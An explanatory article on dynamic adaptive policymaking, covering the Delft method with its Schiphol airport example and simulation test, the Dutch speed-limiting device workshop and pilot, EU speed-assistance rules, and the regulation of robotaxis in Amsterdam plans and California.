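# Dynamic adaptive policymaking for automated driving and as a model for AI regulation

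## How dynamic adaptive policymaking works

Dynamic adaptive policymaking is a method for designing public policy when nobody can forecast its effects with confidence. A government adopts a modest plan immediately, monitors a few named indicators, and decides in advance what it will do if one reaches a set level. Warren Walker, Vincent Marchau, Jan Kwakkel and colleagues, most of them at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, have developed the method since 2001. They have applied it, mostly on paper, to flood protection, road pricing, airports, speed-limiting devices for cars and automated taxis. Marchau and colleagues (2019), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, call it Dynamic Adaptive Planning. The car and taxi studies also make it a candidate model for regulating AI, another technology whose future experts disagree about.

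### Deep uncertainty

The Delft authors designed the method for what they call deep uncertainty. *Adapt or Perish* (Walker, 2014) calls uncertainty deep when experts do not know, or the parties to a decision do not agree on, how the system works, how probable its possible futures are, or how to value the outcomes. Disagreement alone is enough, so a ministry with a good model of air traffic could still face deep uncertainty because residents and airlines value a quiet night very differently.

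Marchau and colleagues place deep uncertainty at the far end of a scale with four levels. At Level 1 the past is a good enough guide, as it is for garbage collection. At Level 2 planners can attach probabilities to what may happen, as when choosing a line in a supermarket. At Level 3 they can identify a few plausible futures but not their probabilities, and a sensible response is like keeping an umbrella in the trunk of the car. Level 4 is deep uncertainty, where either there are too many plausible futures to reduce to a few, or planners know only that they do not know. In the first case, planners can still list possible models, futures and outcomes, but they cannot rank them by likelihood or importance, as Kwakkel and Haasnoot (2019) explain in *Supporting DMDU*.

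Most planning starts from a forecast, and the book uses the Channel Tunnel as a cautionary example. Most traffic studies for the rail tunnel between England and France left out competition from low-cost airlines and price changes by ferry operators. Twenty years after it opened in 1994, the tunnel still carried fewer passengers than forecasters had predicted. Besides faulting forecasts for being wrong, Walker argues that tuning a plan to the most likely future makes it fragile, so that even a small departure from that future can make it perform badly.

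The usual remedy is to write a few scenarios and pick one fixed plan that does tolerably well in most of them. The Delft researchers accept this for Level 3 problems, but they object that under deep uncertainty a handful of scenarios misses most of what could happen. They cite research showing that scenario writers tend to stay close to business as usual and rarely include sharp breaks. If events fall outside the chosen range, officials have a plan with no provision for changing it. This objection is stronger against the fixed plan than against the scenarios, because the Delft method also depends on people imagining what might go wrong. Its users write scenarios to help them do that, but they also prepare to change course.

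Walker also lists resistance and resilience as ways to cope. Resistance means planning for the worst case, which he thinks is likely to be very expensive and still vulnerable to surprises. Resilience means accepting some damage and making sure the system recovers quickly.

### The five design steps

The core idea came from RAND, an American research organisation, where Dewar, Builder, Hix and Levin published a method called Assumption-Based Planning in 1993. They asked planners to find the load-bearing assumptions in an existing plan, meaning those whose failure would stop the plan from meeting its objectives. An assumption is vulnerable if plausible events could make it fail within the plan's lifetime. In 2001 Walker, Rahman and Cave developed this into a stepwise procedure for making new policy. Their advice, as Kwakkel and Haasnoot summarise it, was to immediately take only actions that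 are urgent and that nobody will regret, postpone the rest, and add a monitoring system with responses specified in advance.

In the 2019 book's chapter on the method, Walker, Marchau and Kwakkel illustrate the procedure with Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. They simplified the case heavily and warn readers not to take it for a realistic plan, but it makes the steps concrete.

In Step I, stage setting, planners write down their objectives, constraints, options and criteria for success. Schiphol's operator wanted to give the network of KLM, its hub airline, room to develop further and to limit the nuisance to the region. The authors reworded the first goal as retaining market share, which an airport can do even in a shrinking market, because the original goal assumed that aviation would grow. The options ranged from insulating houses against noise to building a new runway or moving operations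 to a new airport in the North Sea.

Step II produces the initial plan, which earlier papers call the basic policy or basic plan. For Schiphol, it is to use the existing runways more efficiently and more quietly, pay for noise insulation, and draw up plans for more capacity without starting to build it. Planners also list the conditions that must hold for the plan to succeed. At Schiphol, these include keeping market share and preventing any rise in the number of people affected by noise. The rest of the design depends on this list because planners find the plan's weak points by asking how each condition could fail.

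In Step III planners look for those weak points, which the authors call vulnerabilities, and for opportunities as well. They then add actions to be taken as soon as the plan starts. There are five kinds:

- A mitigating action reduces the harm from a vulnerability that is certain or very likely. Schiphol's neighbours were sure to object to the plan, so the airport would offer compensation to residents of the noisiest zone.
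- A hedging action limits the damage from something that may never happen, much as car insurance does. Schiphol would prepare a conversion of its terminal in case KLM left.
- A seizing action takes advantage of an opportunity that is certain or very likely, such as the growing number of passengers who put together their own connecting flights and need help transferring baggage.
- An exploiting action takes advantage of a new development that is still uncertain but could make the plan succeed better or sooner.
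- A shaping action works on the outside world to change the odds. Building a close working relationship with KLM makes its departure less likely, whereas the hedge only softens the blow.

Exploiting is the least developed of these. Walker's 2014 paper lists only the other four, and the Schiphol tables in the 2019 chapter contain no action labeled as exploiting.

In Step IV, planners set up the monitoring. A signpost is an indicator they track to see whether the plan is meeting its goals or whether a vulnerability is appearing. A trigger is the level of a signpost, or the event, at which they take a prepared action. This differs from the more familiar review clause, under which a government looks at a policy again after, say, five years. Kwakkel and Haasnoot stress that under adaptive planning nobody knows the date of a change beforehand, because it depends on the results of the monitoring.

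In Step V, planners prepare the responses. This can include studies, engineering designs, and political and financial plans, which officials keep until they need them. A defensive action clarifies the plan, protects its benefits or meets an outside challenge, without changing the initial plan. A corrective action adjusts the initial plan. A capitalizing action uses an opportunity to improve the plan's results. The fourth response is reassessment, in which planners go back through the design steps because the goals or assumptions behind the whole plan no longer hold. They keep what they learned the first time.

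### The KLM example

After merging with Air France, KLM might have moved much of its business from Schiphol to Charles de Gaulle airport in Paris. That would have been serious for Schiphol, because KLM accounted for 52% of its scheduled aircraft movements. Walker, Marchau and Kwakkel use the two airlines' combined network as the signpost and attach three triggers to it. If KLM moves 25% of its flights, Schiphol takes a defensive action by diversifying the carriers that fly from the airport. At 50%, it takes a corrective action by giving up on hub transfer traffic and rebuilding the terminal for passengers who begin or end their journey in Amsterdam. At 80% or more, planners reassess the entire plan.

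With KLM at 52% of movements, those triggers correspond to losing roughly 13%, 26% and 42% of the airport's scheduled traffic. The chapter describes all its trigger values as illustrative and does not derive them from any analysis of what Schiphol could survive. The example therefore shows what a trigger looks like but gives little help in choosing one. Flights that have already moved are a late sign of an airline's intentions, and rebuilding a terminal takes years, so a real planner would probably also want an earlier signpost. The tables list diversifying carriers both as a hedge to start immediately and as the response at 25%, but the chapter does not explain how much Schiphol should do before the trigger and how much after it.

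The thresholds for noise work the same way but are much tighter. A 2% rise in the number of people affected leads to more insulation, a 5% rise to a limit on landing and take-off slots, and a 7.5% rise to reassessment. A 2% fall in population density allows the airport to release new slots, which is a capitalizing action.

### Adaptation pathways

The Schiphol plan is built around a single initial plan, and nearly everything else in it serves to keep that initial plan on course. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) combined this design with another developed in Dutch water management, where planners expect to replace their measures over the decades and want to know in which order.

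Their central concept is the adaptation tipping point, the condition under which an action no longer meets its stated objectives. A dike, for example, may meet a town's safety standard only up to a certain river level. The date when an action reaches its tipping point is its "sell-by date", which varies with the scenario and comes sooner under rapid climate change. Analysts typically run each action through a large set of simulated futures and look at the spread of dates. A rough estimate is good enough, such as that the tipping point will come in about 50 years, at the earliest in 40 and at the latest in 60.

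Planners next work out which actions can take over when one expires. Haasnoot and colleagues draw the result like a metro map, with time running from left to right, terminal stations where actions stop working, and transfer stations where planners can switch to another action. In their worked example, the current policy begins to miss its targets after four years, and four actions could replace it. Actions A and D would each meet the targets for the next hundred years in every climate scenario. Action B lasts only about five years, after which planners must switch to one of the others. Action C lasts the full century except in scenario X, where planners must also switch. The map shows nine pathways, and a scorecard beside it compares their costs and side effects.

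Unlike a list of options, the map shows a decisionmaker that choosing B means paying for a measure that will soon need replacing, and that choosing C means relying on scenario X not occurring. It also shows lock-ins, where an early choice rules out later ones.

A tipping point is the point at which an action fails, and a trigger is the signal for officials to start on the next one. If the next action takes ten years to build, the trigger has to come at least ten years before the tipping point. Kwakkel and Haasnoot describe the older design, a main plan with contingency actions around it, as "protective adaptivity", and pathways, in which no single plan is the main one, as "dynamic adaptivity". Pathways suit problems with a clear minimum standard and a condition that drifts in a known direction, such as sea level. A planner who fears a sudden event, such as an airline's departure, gets more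 from a prepared response than from a map of when each action will fail.

Water is also the field where governments have seriously adopted adaptive planning. Walker calls such planning the cornerstone of the Dutch climate adaptation strategy for water and mentions work in London, New York, Bangladesh and Vietnam.

### Testing an adaptive plan against a fixed one

Airports were slower to adopt adaptive planning. None had used it by 2010, which *Assessing the Efficacy of Adaptive Airport Strategic Planning* (Kwakkel, Walker and Marchau, 2010) attributes partly to a lack of evidence that it works. Dewar and his colleagues had pointed out in 1993 that nothing done in the short term can prove that a planning method works, and that following one plan for years proves little unless a competing plan runs in parallel. An airport such as Schiphol cannot follow two plans at once. The Delft researchers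 therefore turned to simulation, which they compared to the animal tests that come before clinical trials in medicine.

*Assessing the Efficacy of Dynamic Adaptive Planning of Infrastructure* (Kwakkel, Walker and Marchau, 2012) is the journal version of the 2010 conference paper. The design and figures below come from the conference paper.

The researchers used a simple model of the airport that calculates noise, risk to people on the ground, carbon monoxide emissions and use of runway capacity for each of 30 years. Small programs generated possible futures by varying the wind, the Dutch population, and progress in engines and air traffic control. Demand followed a random walk, with a growth rate drawn each year and applied to the previous year's traffic. The researchers generated 40 combinations of the other uncertainties and tested each plan 50 times under every combination, with a new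 random walk each time, for a total of 2,000 runs per plan.

The fixed plan was a conventional airport Master Plan. It opened a new runway in 2020 and moved up to 70,000 flights a year to other Dutch airports between 2015 and 2020, regardless of demand. Under the adaptive plan, Schiphol prepared the same measures and waited. If traffic passed 450,000 flights a year, Schiphol began building the runway, which became available five years later. As traffic approached 510,000, some flights moved to Lelystad and Eindhoven airports, and above that figure the plan was to be reassessed. Growth in the area affected by noise also triggered action. At 20% the airport limited slots, at 50% it limited them further, and at 75% the plan was again to be reassessed.

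| Outcome, lowest to highest across all runs | Fixed plan | Adaptive plan |
|---|---|---|
| Noise area after 30 years (km²) | 2.4 to 44.2 | 6.7 to 37.8 |
| Largest noise area in any year (km²) | 17.3 to 44.9 | 17.3 to 40.0 |
| Cumulative expected casualties on the ground (model index) | 0.6 to 2.4 | 0.7 to 1.9 |
| Runway capacity in use after 30 years (1 = full) | 0.06 to 1.2 | 0.3 to 1.3 |
| Flights the airport could not accommodate | 0 to 540,449 | 0 to 948,461 |

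The adaptive plan produced a narrower range of results than the fixed plan on every measure in the table except the last. After thirty years, its worst noise result was better than the fixed plan's worst, but its best was not as good. It also avoided many of the cases in which Schiphol ended up with a runway it did not need. On the last measure, flights turned away, the adaptive plan's worst case was about 75% higher than the fixed plan's, because the noise triggers restricted slots when demand was high.

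In many individual runs, however, the fixed plan did better on noise, ground risk and emissions, because it always sent 70,000 flights elsewhere. Kwakkel and colleagues say that the model ignored the nuisance at the airports that received those flights. When they combined five indicators into a single score, the adaptive plan had fewer bad results, but its best results were slightly worse. In the 2012 article, they report that the fixed plan outperformed the adaptive one in only a small part of the futures.

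This is decent evidence that waiting for demand before building narrows the range of outcomes, but it is harder to tell from it whether the whole method works. The authors note that real governments would revise a failing Master Plan, usually after long renegotiation, while the simulated one never changed. That made the simulated plan easier to outperform. They also left out costs, arguing that including them would only have helped the adaptive plan, which saved money by avoiding unneeded runways. Yzer, Walker and colleagues (2014), in *Dynamic Adaptive Policies*, later compared costs and benefits at Schiphol and favoured the adaptive plan, but treated this result as a first indication.

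The distribution that best fitted past growth at the world's thirty largest airports had extreme swings, but it allowed demand to fall by more than 100%, which is impossible. The researchers therefore used a milder distribution that fitted almost as well. That choice is defensible, but it meant the test included fewer of the severe shocks that the method is designed to handle. The single score also weighted the five indicators equally, although disagreement about such weights is part of the definition of deep uncertainty.

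The simulation also skipped the hardest parts of the method. When a run reached the trigger for reassessment, the program recorded it and continued with the old plan. Whenever traffic passed 450,000 flights, the runway went ahead, because the simulation didn't include hesitant ministers or lawsuits from residents. Kwakkel and colleagues regard the institutions needed to carry out such plans as the main open research question.

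### What the method costs

Marchau and colleagues expect the benefits of methods for planning under deep uncertainty, such as dynamic adaptive policymaking, to exceed the costs when the uncertainty is deep, decisionmakers have many options, and the system is complex enough to surprise experts. If the uncertainties are well understood or there is little freedom of choice, they see few benefits over ordinary forecasting.

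Even where adaptive planning is suitable, it can cost more than a fixed plan if the prepared responses are never needed. For example, designing a sixth runway costs money even if no one builds it. As with insurance, a government can decide whether the protection is worth the cost. Walker, Marchau and Kwakkel also warn that monitoring may be complicated to set up and expensive to maintain over a long period. In the Schiphol example alone, planners must track airline networks, noise complaints, population, wind and the capacity of rival airports.

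They also expect policymakers and politicians to resist committing in advance to later actions. In the Schiphol case, politicians would have to agree, while KLM was still flying, that the country's main airport would stop being a hub once the airline had lost half its flights.

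## The Dutch plan for speed-limiting devices

Marchau and Walker (2003) sketched how the method might work for cars seven years before they and other Delft researchers tried it with Dutch officials. *Dealing With Uncertainty in Implementing Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* covers electronic systems that support drivers or take over part of their work, from keeping a safe distance to a full autopilot. Marchau and Walker complained that governments tended to "sit and wait" while the market decided which systems reached the road. They thought this could slow the technology, or produce systems that suited manufacturers and buyers but did little for wider transport goals.

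Governments had some reason to hesitate, because most estimates of the benefits came from controlled experiments and assumed that every car had a perfectly working system and every driver used it as intended. On real roads, few cars had such systems, some systems malfunctioned, and drivers behaved in unexpected ways. Marchau and Walker accepted these problems but thought a government could start where the gains looked largest and learn as it went.

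The initial plan was to introduce particular systems for unsafe drivers, such as the young, on unsafe roads, such as city streets, and in unsafe conditions, such as fog. The choice of system would be based on accident statistics. On Dutch roads with limits up to 50 km/h, the best candidate was intelligent speed adaptation, which warns the driver of the speed limit or keeps the car within it. It could cut deaths on those roads by an estimated 38% and injuries by 30%. On roads with limits of 100 to 120 km/h, it could cut deaths by only 10%, compared with 35% for a system that keeps a car from drifting out of its lane. These estimates did not account for how many cars would have the systems or how many drivers would use them.

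In experiments, drivers with speed adaptation took more risks when judging gaps in traffic, and became less vigilant and more impatient. Marchau and Walker therefore wanted the government to monitor driving behaviour and to act when risky driving reached a set level, for example by barring unsafe drivers from certain types of road. They did not propose a level. Researchers were still developing procedures for setting such triggers, and the paper ends by listing trigger events and their values as future work.

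The gap mattered most for serious accidents. If speed limiters in a town received the motorway limit by mistake and people died, the authors thought the government might have to reconsider or abandon the policy. In a second plan, for systems that reduce congestion, they suggested that better technology and extra safeguards might be enough after a large accident. An official could not tell from the paper which response a given accident would require.

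### The ministry's plan for three kinds of driver

By 2010 the Dutch transport ministry had its own strategy for speed adaptation. That December, Marchau, Walker and Jan-Willem van der Pas, who was completing a doctorate on the subject, brought officials and experts together to turn the strategy into an adaptive plan. Until then, researchers had done almost all the adaptive planning themselves. The three describe the workshop in a chapter of the 2019 book.

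The devices differ in how much they leave to the driver. An advisory device only displays the limit and reminds the driver when it changes. A voluntary one holds the car to the limit unless the driver turns that control off. A mandatory one always holds the car to the limit. The simplest devices use only fixed, posted limits, while dynamic ones also apply temporary lower limits for fog, slippery roads or accidents ahead. The workshop's organisers took their estimates of the benefits from a 2005 British study by Carsten and Tate.

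| Type of device | Fewer injury accidents, fixed limits | Fewer injury accidents, dynamic limits | Fewer fatal accidents, fixed limits | Fewer fatal accidents, dynamic limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory | 10% | 13% | 18% | 24% |
| Voluntary | 10% | 18% | 19% | 32% |
| Mandatory | 20% | 36% | 37% | 59% |

With fixed speed limits, a device that drivers can turn off prevents barely more fatal accidents than one that only displays the limit. A mandatory device prevents about twice as many. Dynamic limits prevent considerably more, but only if the car receives correct and current information.

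The ministry wanted to match the device to the driver. For compliant drivers, it planned a campaign to get them to switch on the speed alert in their navigation devices. It aimed for half of those who owned and used such a device to be using the alert by 2013. Less compliant drivers could choose their own type of speed adaptation, with incentives from insurers and leasing companies. The ministry wanted such an offer to be available to half of car owners and half of lease drivers by 2013.

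Instead of losing their licences, as they would under the existing rules, notorious speeders would have to drive with a device that prevented speeding. The ministry would first run a pilot and then decide, also before 2013, whether to go ahead. A second phase would follow in 2013. The ministry had not yet defined it but was considering more restrictive devices.

### The workshop

Eighteen people took part: four policymakers, seven scientists, five consultants, a developer of speed-adaptation systems and an insurance specialist. All had more than six years of experience. The organisers list no carmaker among them, although the group later named opposition from the car industry as a vulnerability. Participants typed their contributions on laptops in a meeting room. Everyone could read the entries but not see who had written them, so nobody could dominate the discussion.

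The organisers had prepared the first two steps of the method by adopting the ministry's strategy as the initial plan. The group listed the plan's strengths, weaknesses, opportunities and threats, ranked the top ten in each category, and scored these from one to five for uncertainty and for importance. For items that scored high on both, the group used a flowchart to decide whether to act immediately or wait for a trigger.

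One worry was that forcing limiters on offenders would make the public see every speed-adaptation device as a punishment. As a hedge, the group wanted to separate the pilot from the rest of the plan and use a different name for the device, which the ministry was already calling a "speed lock". Officials would monitor press coverage, public acceptance and questions in parliament, and run a media campaign if necessary. The group also saw an opportunity in people's emotional attachment to cars, and suggested recruiting racing drivers and the presenters of the television show *Top Gear*. The ministry could set an example by fitting the devices to its own fleet.

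### One vulnerability from start to finish

The workshop's most fully developed example is the speed-limit database. A speed limiter needs the right limit for the place, the time and the type of vehicle. Participants were fairly certain that the data would contain errors but very unsure what the consequences would be. They decided to act immediately. The government would settle who was responsible for the data before introducing any devices, invite bids to build a database, and have a third party under public supervision guarantee its quality. Roadside beacons would override the stored limit where necessary.

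They also chose the accuracy of the database as a signpost and prepared responses in case it was too low. A defensive action would improve the data, while a corrective action would change the plan by halting some types of device, letting drivers switch off or overrule the limiter, or allowing it to work only where the data were good enough.

The participants did not specify how far accuracy could fall before the government should act. In the chapter, the organisers suggest as examples that the defensive action might start below 97% accuracy and the corrective action below 60%, but they say that proper values would have to come from the literature or from modelling. The lower figure looks too lenient for some devices. At 61%, about two limits in five would be wrong and the government would still only be improving its data. Drivers might put up with that from a warning light, but hardly from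 a device that holds the car to 50 km/h on an 80 km/h road. A workable plan would probably need separate triggers for each type of device.

Participants didn't set trigger values for the other vulnerabilities either. Time was short, but the organisers also concluded that setting a trigger takes specialised knowledge that a general meeting of experts lacks. They suggest providing a fast, simple transport model so that participants can test values as they discuss them. They also propose replacing the single workshop with a task force that meets three times. The problem that Marchau and Walker had left for future research in 2003 was still unsolved.

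Participants also found it hard to decide which actions to take at once and which to leave until a trigger occurred, and the method included no criteria for choosing. This was partly because a problem can be certain in one respect and uncertain in another. For example, satellite positioning will sometimes fail in tunnels, but one participant classed this as uncertain because nobody knew how much harm it would do. The organisers recommend judging the likelihood of an event separately from the size of its effects. They also noticed that the group concentrated on notorious speeders or on the plan as a whole, and said little specifically about the other two kinds of driver.

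### Nine surprises and a questionnaire

The group then tested its plan against nine unlikely but disruptive scenarios. In one, hackers deceived the devices so that drivers could speed unnoticed. In another, the United States reduced the accuracy of its satellite positioning until the devices became unsafe. Participants discussed how each scenario would affect traffic and the plan, and judged that the plan could cope with six of the nine. The chapter gives no details of the three failures, although those details would have been the most useful result for improving the plan.

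Afterwards the participants rated statements in a questionnaire from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The median rating was 4 for the statements that the method suited speed adaptation, that an adaptive plan improved the chance of reaching the policy's goals, and that its benefits would exceed its costs under deep uncertainty. The median was also 4 for the statement that policymakers are capable of this kind of analysis, but about a quarter of the ratings for that statement were 2 or lower.

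The organisers' summary is more favourable than some of these numbers. They count the method's fit with current Dutch policymaking as a positive result and report that participants agreed that adaptive plans take more time than fixed ones, but both statements had a median of 3, which means neither agree nor disagree. For the statement that the workshop's output could be used in real planning, the published table gives a maximum of 4 and an interquartile range reaching 5, so one of those figures must be wrong.

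Even without these slips, the questionnaire and the scenario test would show only what 18 people thought of a design they had just made. No second group planned the same policy in the usual way, and nobody put the adaptive plan into operation. The organisers had used the ministry's real strategy partly to compare the two plans a few years later, but their 2019 chapter does not include this comparison.

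### What the Netherlands did

The pilot for notorious speeders went ahead in 2011. Van der Pas, van Ingen and de Wildt evaluated it for the national road authority in *Snelheidsslot en snelheidsmonitor* (2012). Some volunteers drove with a speed lock, which continuously held the car to the limit. Others had a speed monitor, which gave warnings first and imposed a temporary lock if the driver kept speeding. Fifty-one drivers completed the trial, and the devices were active for three months.

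Both devices sharply reduced speeding, but drivers went back to their old speeding habits once the devices were off. In 2003 Marchau and Walker had worried about inattention and frustration. Drivers in the trial reported paying less attention to speed limits, but they also said they felt less aggressive and followed other cars less closely. Other road users tailgated and overtook them more.

The hacking scenario became more plausible within a year of the workshop, when security testers hired for the trial took control of the in-car unit with an ordinary laptop. Drivers could also bypass the speed lock by using cruise control. The organisers had asked them not to, but 28% of those with a speed lock admitted using cruise control at least sometimes.

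The trial also tested the speed-limit data. Drivers could press an emergency button to lift the restriction, and in 352 cases they did so because the limit was actually wrong, including 307 in built-up areas. Participants estimated that 89% of the limits were correct at the start and 94% by the end. If those estimates were roughly right, accuracy stayed below the illustrative 97% trigger throughout. The trial team corrected the map, much as the adaptive plan would have required. Van der Pas and colleagues considered the corrected map reliable enough for the trial area, but concluded that the devices were not ready for use against serious offenders.

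The minister of infrastructure agreed and, in a letter to parliament dated 5 June 2012, declined to adopt the speed lock for the time being (Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Milieu, *Maatregelen verkeersveiligheid*, 2012). The lock had not changed drivers' behaviour permanently, only one company had bid to supply it, and it worked only in the half of the Dutch fleet with electronic accelerators. She also considered the existing digital maps too inaccurate. The lack of lasting change counts against the lock as a temporary penalty more than as permanent equipment, since the device did work while it was on. She turned instead to voluntary schemes in which leasing companies and insurers would record how people drove.

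The government had therefore run its pilot and made the decision that its initial plan had scheduled for before 2013. Both steps were already in the ministry's strategy before the workshop. The minister's letter mentions no triggers or prepared responses, and the workshop's organisers do not report that the ministry adopted the adaptive version of the plan.

### The European requirement

European law eventually made speed adaptation compulsory, under the name intelligent speed assistance. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019) requires it in new motor vehicles, but drivers must be able to switch it off and to exceed the limit even when it is on. It switches back on each time the driver starts the vehicle. According to the European Commission, the requirement took effect on 6 July 2022 for new types of vehicle and on 7 July 2024 for all new vehicles.

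More detailed rules had to specify how the car should get the driver's attention, and these were contested. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) wanted to allow only an accelerator pedal that pushes back or a system that controls the speed itself. It cited a carmakers' survey in which drivers were 90% likely to switch off a system with sound warnings. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) nevertheless lets manufacturers choose among several methods, including a flashing light followed by a sound lasting at most five seconds.

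The EU requirement differs greatly from the Dutch plan. The workshop's organisers had described speed adaptation for everybody as doing "the wrong thing", but the EU required it for every buyer of a new car, though in a weak form. From the start, drivers could switch off or overrule the device, options the workshop had held in reserve in case the data proved poor. These options make an incorrect limit far less dangerous, but on Carsten and Tate's estimates they also give up much of the safety benefit. The benefit is also arriving slowly. In January 2026, ETSC (2026) warned that the EU's vehicle safety rules would prevent fewer deaths than expected because Europeans are keeping their cars for longer.

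The EU set a numerical standard for accuracy, which the workshop had been unable to do. In a road test before approval, the system must identify the correct speed limit for at least 90% of the distance driven, and for at least 80% on each of three types of road. Manufacturers must maintain that reliability for 14 years.

In June 2026 Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-safety organisation, called for a different test, as Salisbury (2026) reported in *Thatcham Research Calls for ISA Testing Reform*. Its researchers had driven three vehicles on real roads and checked the system at every change of speed limit, according to the website IOTA. Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests* reported errors at up to one in four sign changes, a result that Auto Express' *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs* attributed to one model, the MG ZS.

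Three cars are too few to judge the whole market, but the objection to the official measure doesn't depend on the number of cars tested. Suppose a car passes four changes of limit on a ten-kilometre trip, misses one, and displays the wrong limit for the next kilometre. It is right for 90% of the distance but wrong at one change in four, and the change it missed may have been at the entrance to a village. The Dutch workshop's signpost, the "level of accuracy/reliability" of the database, didn't specify whether to measure accuracy by distance or by changes of limit.

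The EU also monitors use of the systems by requiring manufacturers to report the share of driving time or distance for which they are switched on and how often drivers override the limit. National authorities pass combined figures to the European Commission, starting in July 2024 and then at least every six months for two years. The Commission set itself a deadline of 31 December 2025 to assess how well the different warnings work. These figures could serve as signposts, but the rules contain no triggers, so even very low use would not oblige the Commission to take any particular action.

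## The automated taxi plan and how robotaxis were later regulated

Walker and Marchau (2016) returned to automated driving with a plan for taxis that might eventually need no driver. They outlined it for a workshop in Amsterdam in *Dynamic Adaptive Policymaking for the Sustainable City*. Marchau, Walker and Meurs (2017) worked it out for that city in more detail in *Adaptieve planning voor duurzame steden*, though they called the case simplified and hypothetical. Walker and Marchau (2017) also presented the taxi case to English-speaking readers in *Dynamic adaptive policymaking for the sustainable city*.

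As in 2003, they wanted governments to stop waiting for the market, because the potential benefits were large. The Dutch article cites an estimate by Burns and colleagues that 9,000 self-driving taxis could replace New York's 13,000 ordinary ones. The average wait would fall from five minutes to 36 seconds, and the cost of a trip from about $7.80 to $1. But the article also cites a Boston Consulting Group forecast that the distance travelled by car in Amsterdam would double if self-driving vehicles could use the city's main roads, partly because people would give up public transport and bicycles.

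### The plan for Amsterdam

The city government would begin with an Uber-like service in partly automated cars. The cars would drive themselves, with a trained taxi driver on board to take over when the system alerted them. The service could start as a small, closely monitored pilot in one part of the city. Driverless taxis would follow if the technology became good enough.

The plan would succeed only if six conditions held:

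1. Regional and national governments and other interested parties support it.
2. Taxi drivers, taxi companies and travellers accept it.
3. Demand for taxis develops as forecast.
4. The supply of other transport develops as forecast.
5. The technology works well.
6. The taxis help with the city's wider goals, such as safer roads, less congestion, cleaner air and better use of space.

Two of these conditions are forecasts, which is odd because the method is based on the premise that forecasts are unreliable. In practice they serve as a baseline, and the city changes the service if demand is higher or lower than forecast. The table below lists the main vulnerabilities and opportunities from the 2017 Dutch article.

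| What could happen | Action at the start | Signpost | Prepared response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand is too low | Plan services for other groups and neighbouring areas | Use of the taxis, with a "critical" lower limit | Offer those services; if demand stays too low, reassess the plan |
| Demand is too high | Plan a larger fleet | Use of the taxis, with a "critical" upper limit | Expand the fleet |
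| Drivers, companies or travellers object | Explain the benefits, give demonstrations, inform travellers about privacy | Opposition in each group | Improve privacy protection, subsidise users and fleet owners, or postpone the taxis |
| The technology fails | Provide insurance and set up a safety board | Technical performance | The board investigates; after a major incident, reassess the plan |
| Full automation becomes possible | Plan the upgrade, prepare legislation, negotiate compensation with drivers | Progress in vehicle technology | Upgrade the fleet and change the law |

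The insurance would pay for damage, and the safety board would find out why a car had failed. Marchau and colleagues wanted the city to settle liability before the move to driverless taxis, since liability could shift from the driver to the manufacturer. They also suggested flexible rules. For example, the government could temporarily allow slow driverless taxis in limited areas and pass complete legislation after gaining some experience with them.

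The two versions differ on when the city offers subsidies to taxi companies. In the presentation it offers them from the start, but in the article's table it offers them only if opposition persists. Participants in the 2010 workshop on speed limiters also had trouble deciding what to do immediately and what to leave for later.

None of the triggers in the presentation or the Dutch article has a number. Demand must cross a "critical" limit, and support from other governments must fall below a level set in advance, but neither source specifies the limit or the level. Other triggers are events. A technical failure leads to an investigation, and a major one leads to a reassessment of the entire plan. An event can work as a trigger without a number if officials can recognise it, but here they would have to decide after an accident whether it was major. The 2003 plans have much the same gap.

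### Permits in California

Companies have tested and run robotaxis on a large scale in California. Their history there can show whether the Delft plan's assumptions were sound, but not how well the plan would have worked, because no regulator is known to have adopted it.

For the initial plan, the Delft researchers chose cars that drive themselves but need a human ready to take over. The assumption behind that choice failed early. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, in San Francisco in 2022 and in Los Angeles in 2023. Cars of the kind the researchers chose are still very rare, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation. California requires a human in the car at first, but only while a company is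 testing.

In California, state agencies rather than the city regulate robotaxis. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits for the vehicles, and the Public Utilities Commission regulates commercial passenger services. CBS News reported that after the DMV approved a wider operating area for Waymo, the company still needed the commission's approval to carry passengers in San Diego.

The DMV adopted its current rules in April 2026 and described them in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). A manufacturer must test with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply to offer a commercial service. It must complete 50,000 miles in each phase of testing, or 500,000 for heavy vehicles. It must also prepare a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle, its software and the way the company operates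 it are safe. According to a paper from the California State Assembly, 36 companies had permits to test with a driver and six had permits to test without one.

The mileage requirement is a threshold set in advance, but it is a weak test of safety. By Waymo's calculation, human drivers in the areas where it operates have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. A self-driving car that was no safer than a human driver would therefore average about 0.2 injury crashes in 50,000 miles, and would usually complete a phase without any. Even a car five times as dangerous would average only about one. Marchau and colleagues had cited an estimate by Kalra and Paddock that self-driving cars would need to drive hundreds of millions of kilometres, and perhaps hundreds of billions, to demonstrate that they prevent casualties. Much therefore depends on the safety case, for which the DMV's announcement gives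 no numerical standard.

The rules list ways the DMV can restrict a company but don't specify what would trigger them. The DMV may limit the size of a fleet, where it drives, how fast and in what weather "when necessary for public safety", and the department decides when that is. The Delft method requires both responses and triggers, and the responses are arguably the easier part.

The rules for emergencies are closer to a complete contingent action because they set the response in advance. Once local officials close an area electronically, companies must direct their vehicles to leave it within two minutes. Officials still use their judgement to declare the emergency.

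### Crash reports without mileage

Regulators collected plenty of information that could serve as signposts. Since 2014 California has required companies with testing permits to report each year how often a safety driver had to take control. Their vehicles covered more than nine million test miles in the year to November 2025, according to the California DMV. Since 2021 the federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems anywhere in the country.

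The federal reports have a serious gap, because companies must report their crashes but not how far their cars have driven. IIHS researchers went through the reports from 2021 to 2024 and found 736 crashes on public roads with the automation switched on. They judged 22% of these serious enough for an ordinary driver to have reported to the police. Of those, 89 involved Waymo, 50 involved Cruise, ten involved Zoox and ten involved other companies. The researchers could work out a crash rate only for Waymo, because it is the only company that voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage.

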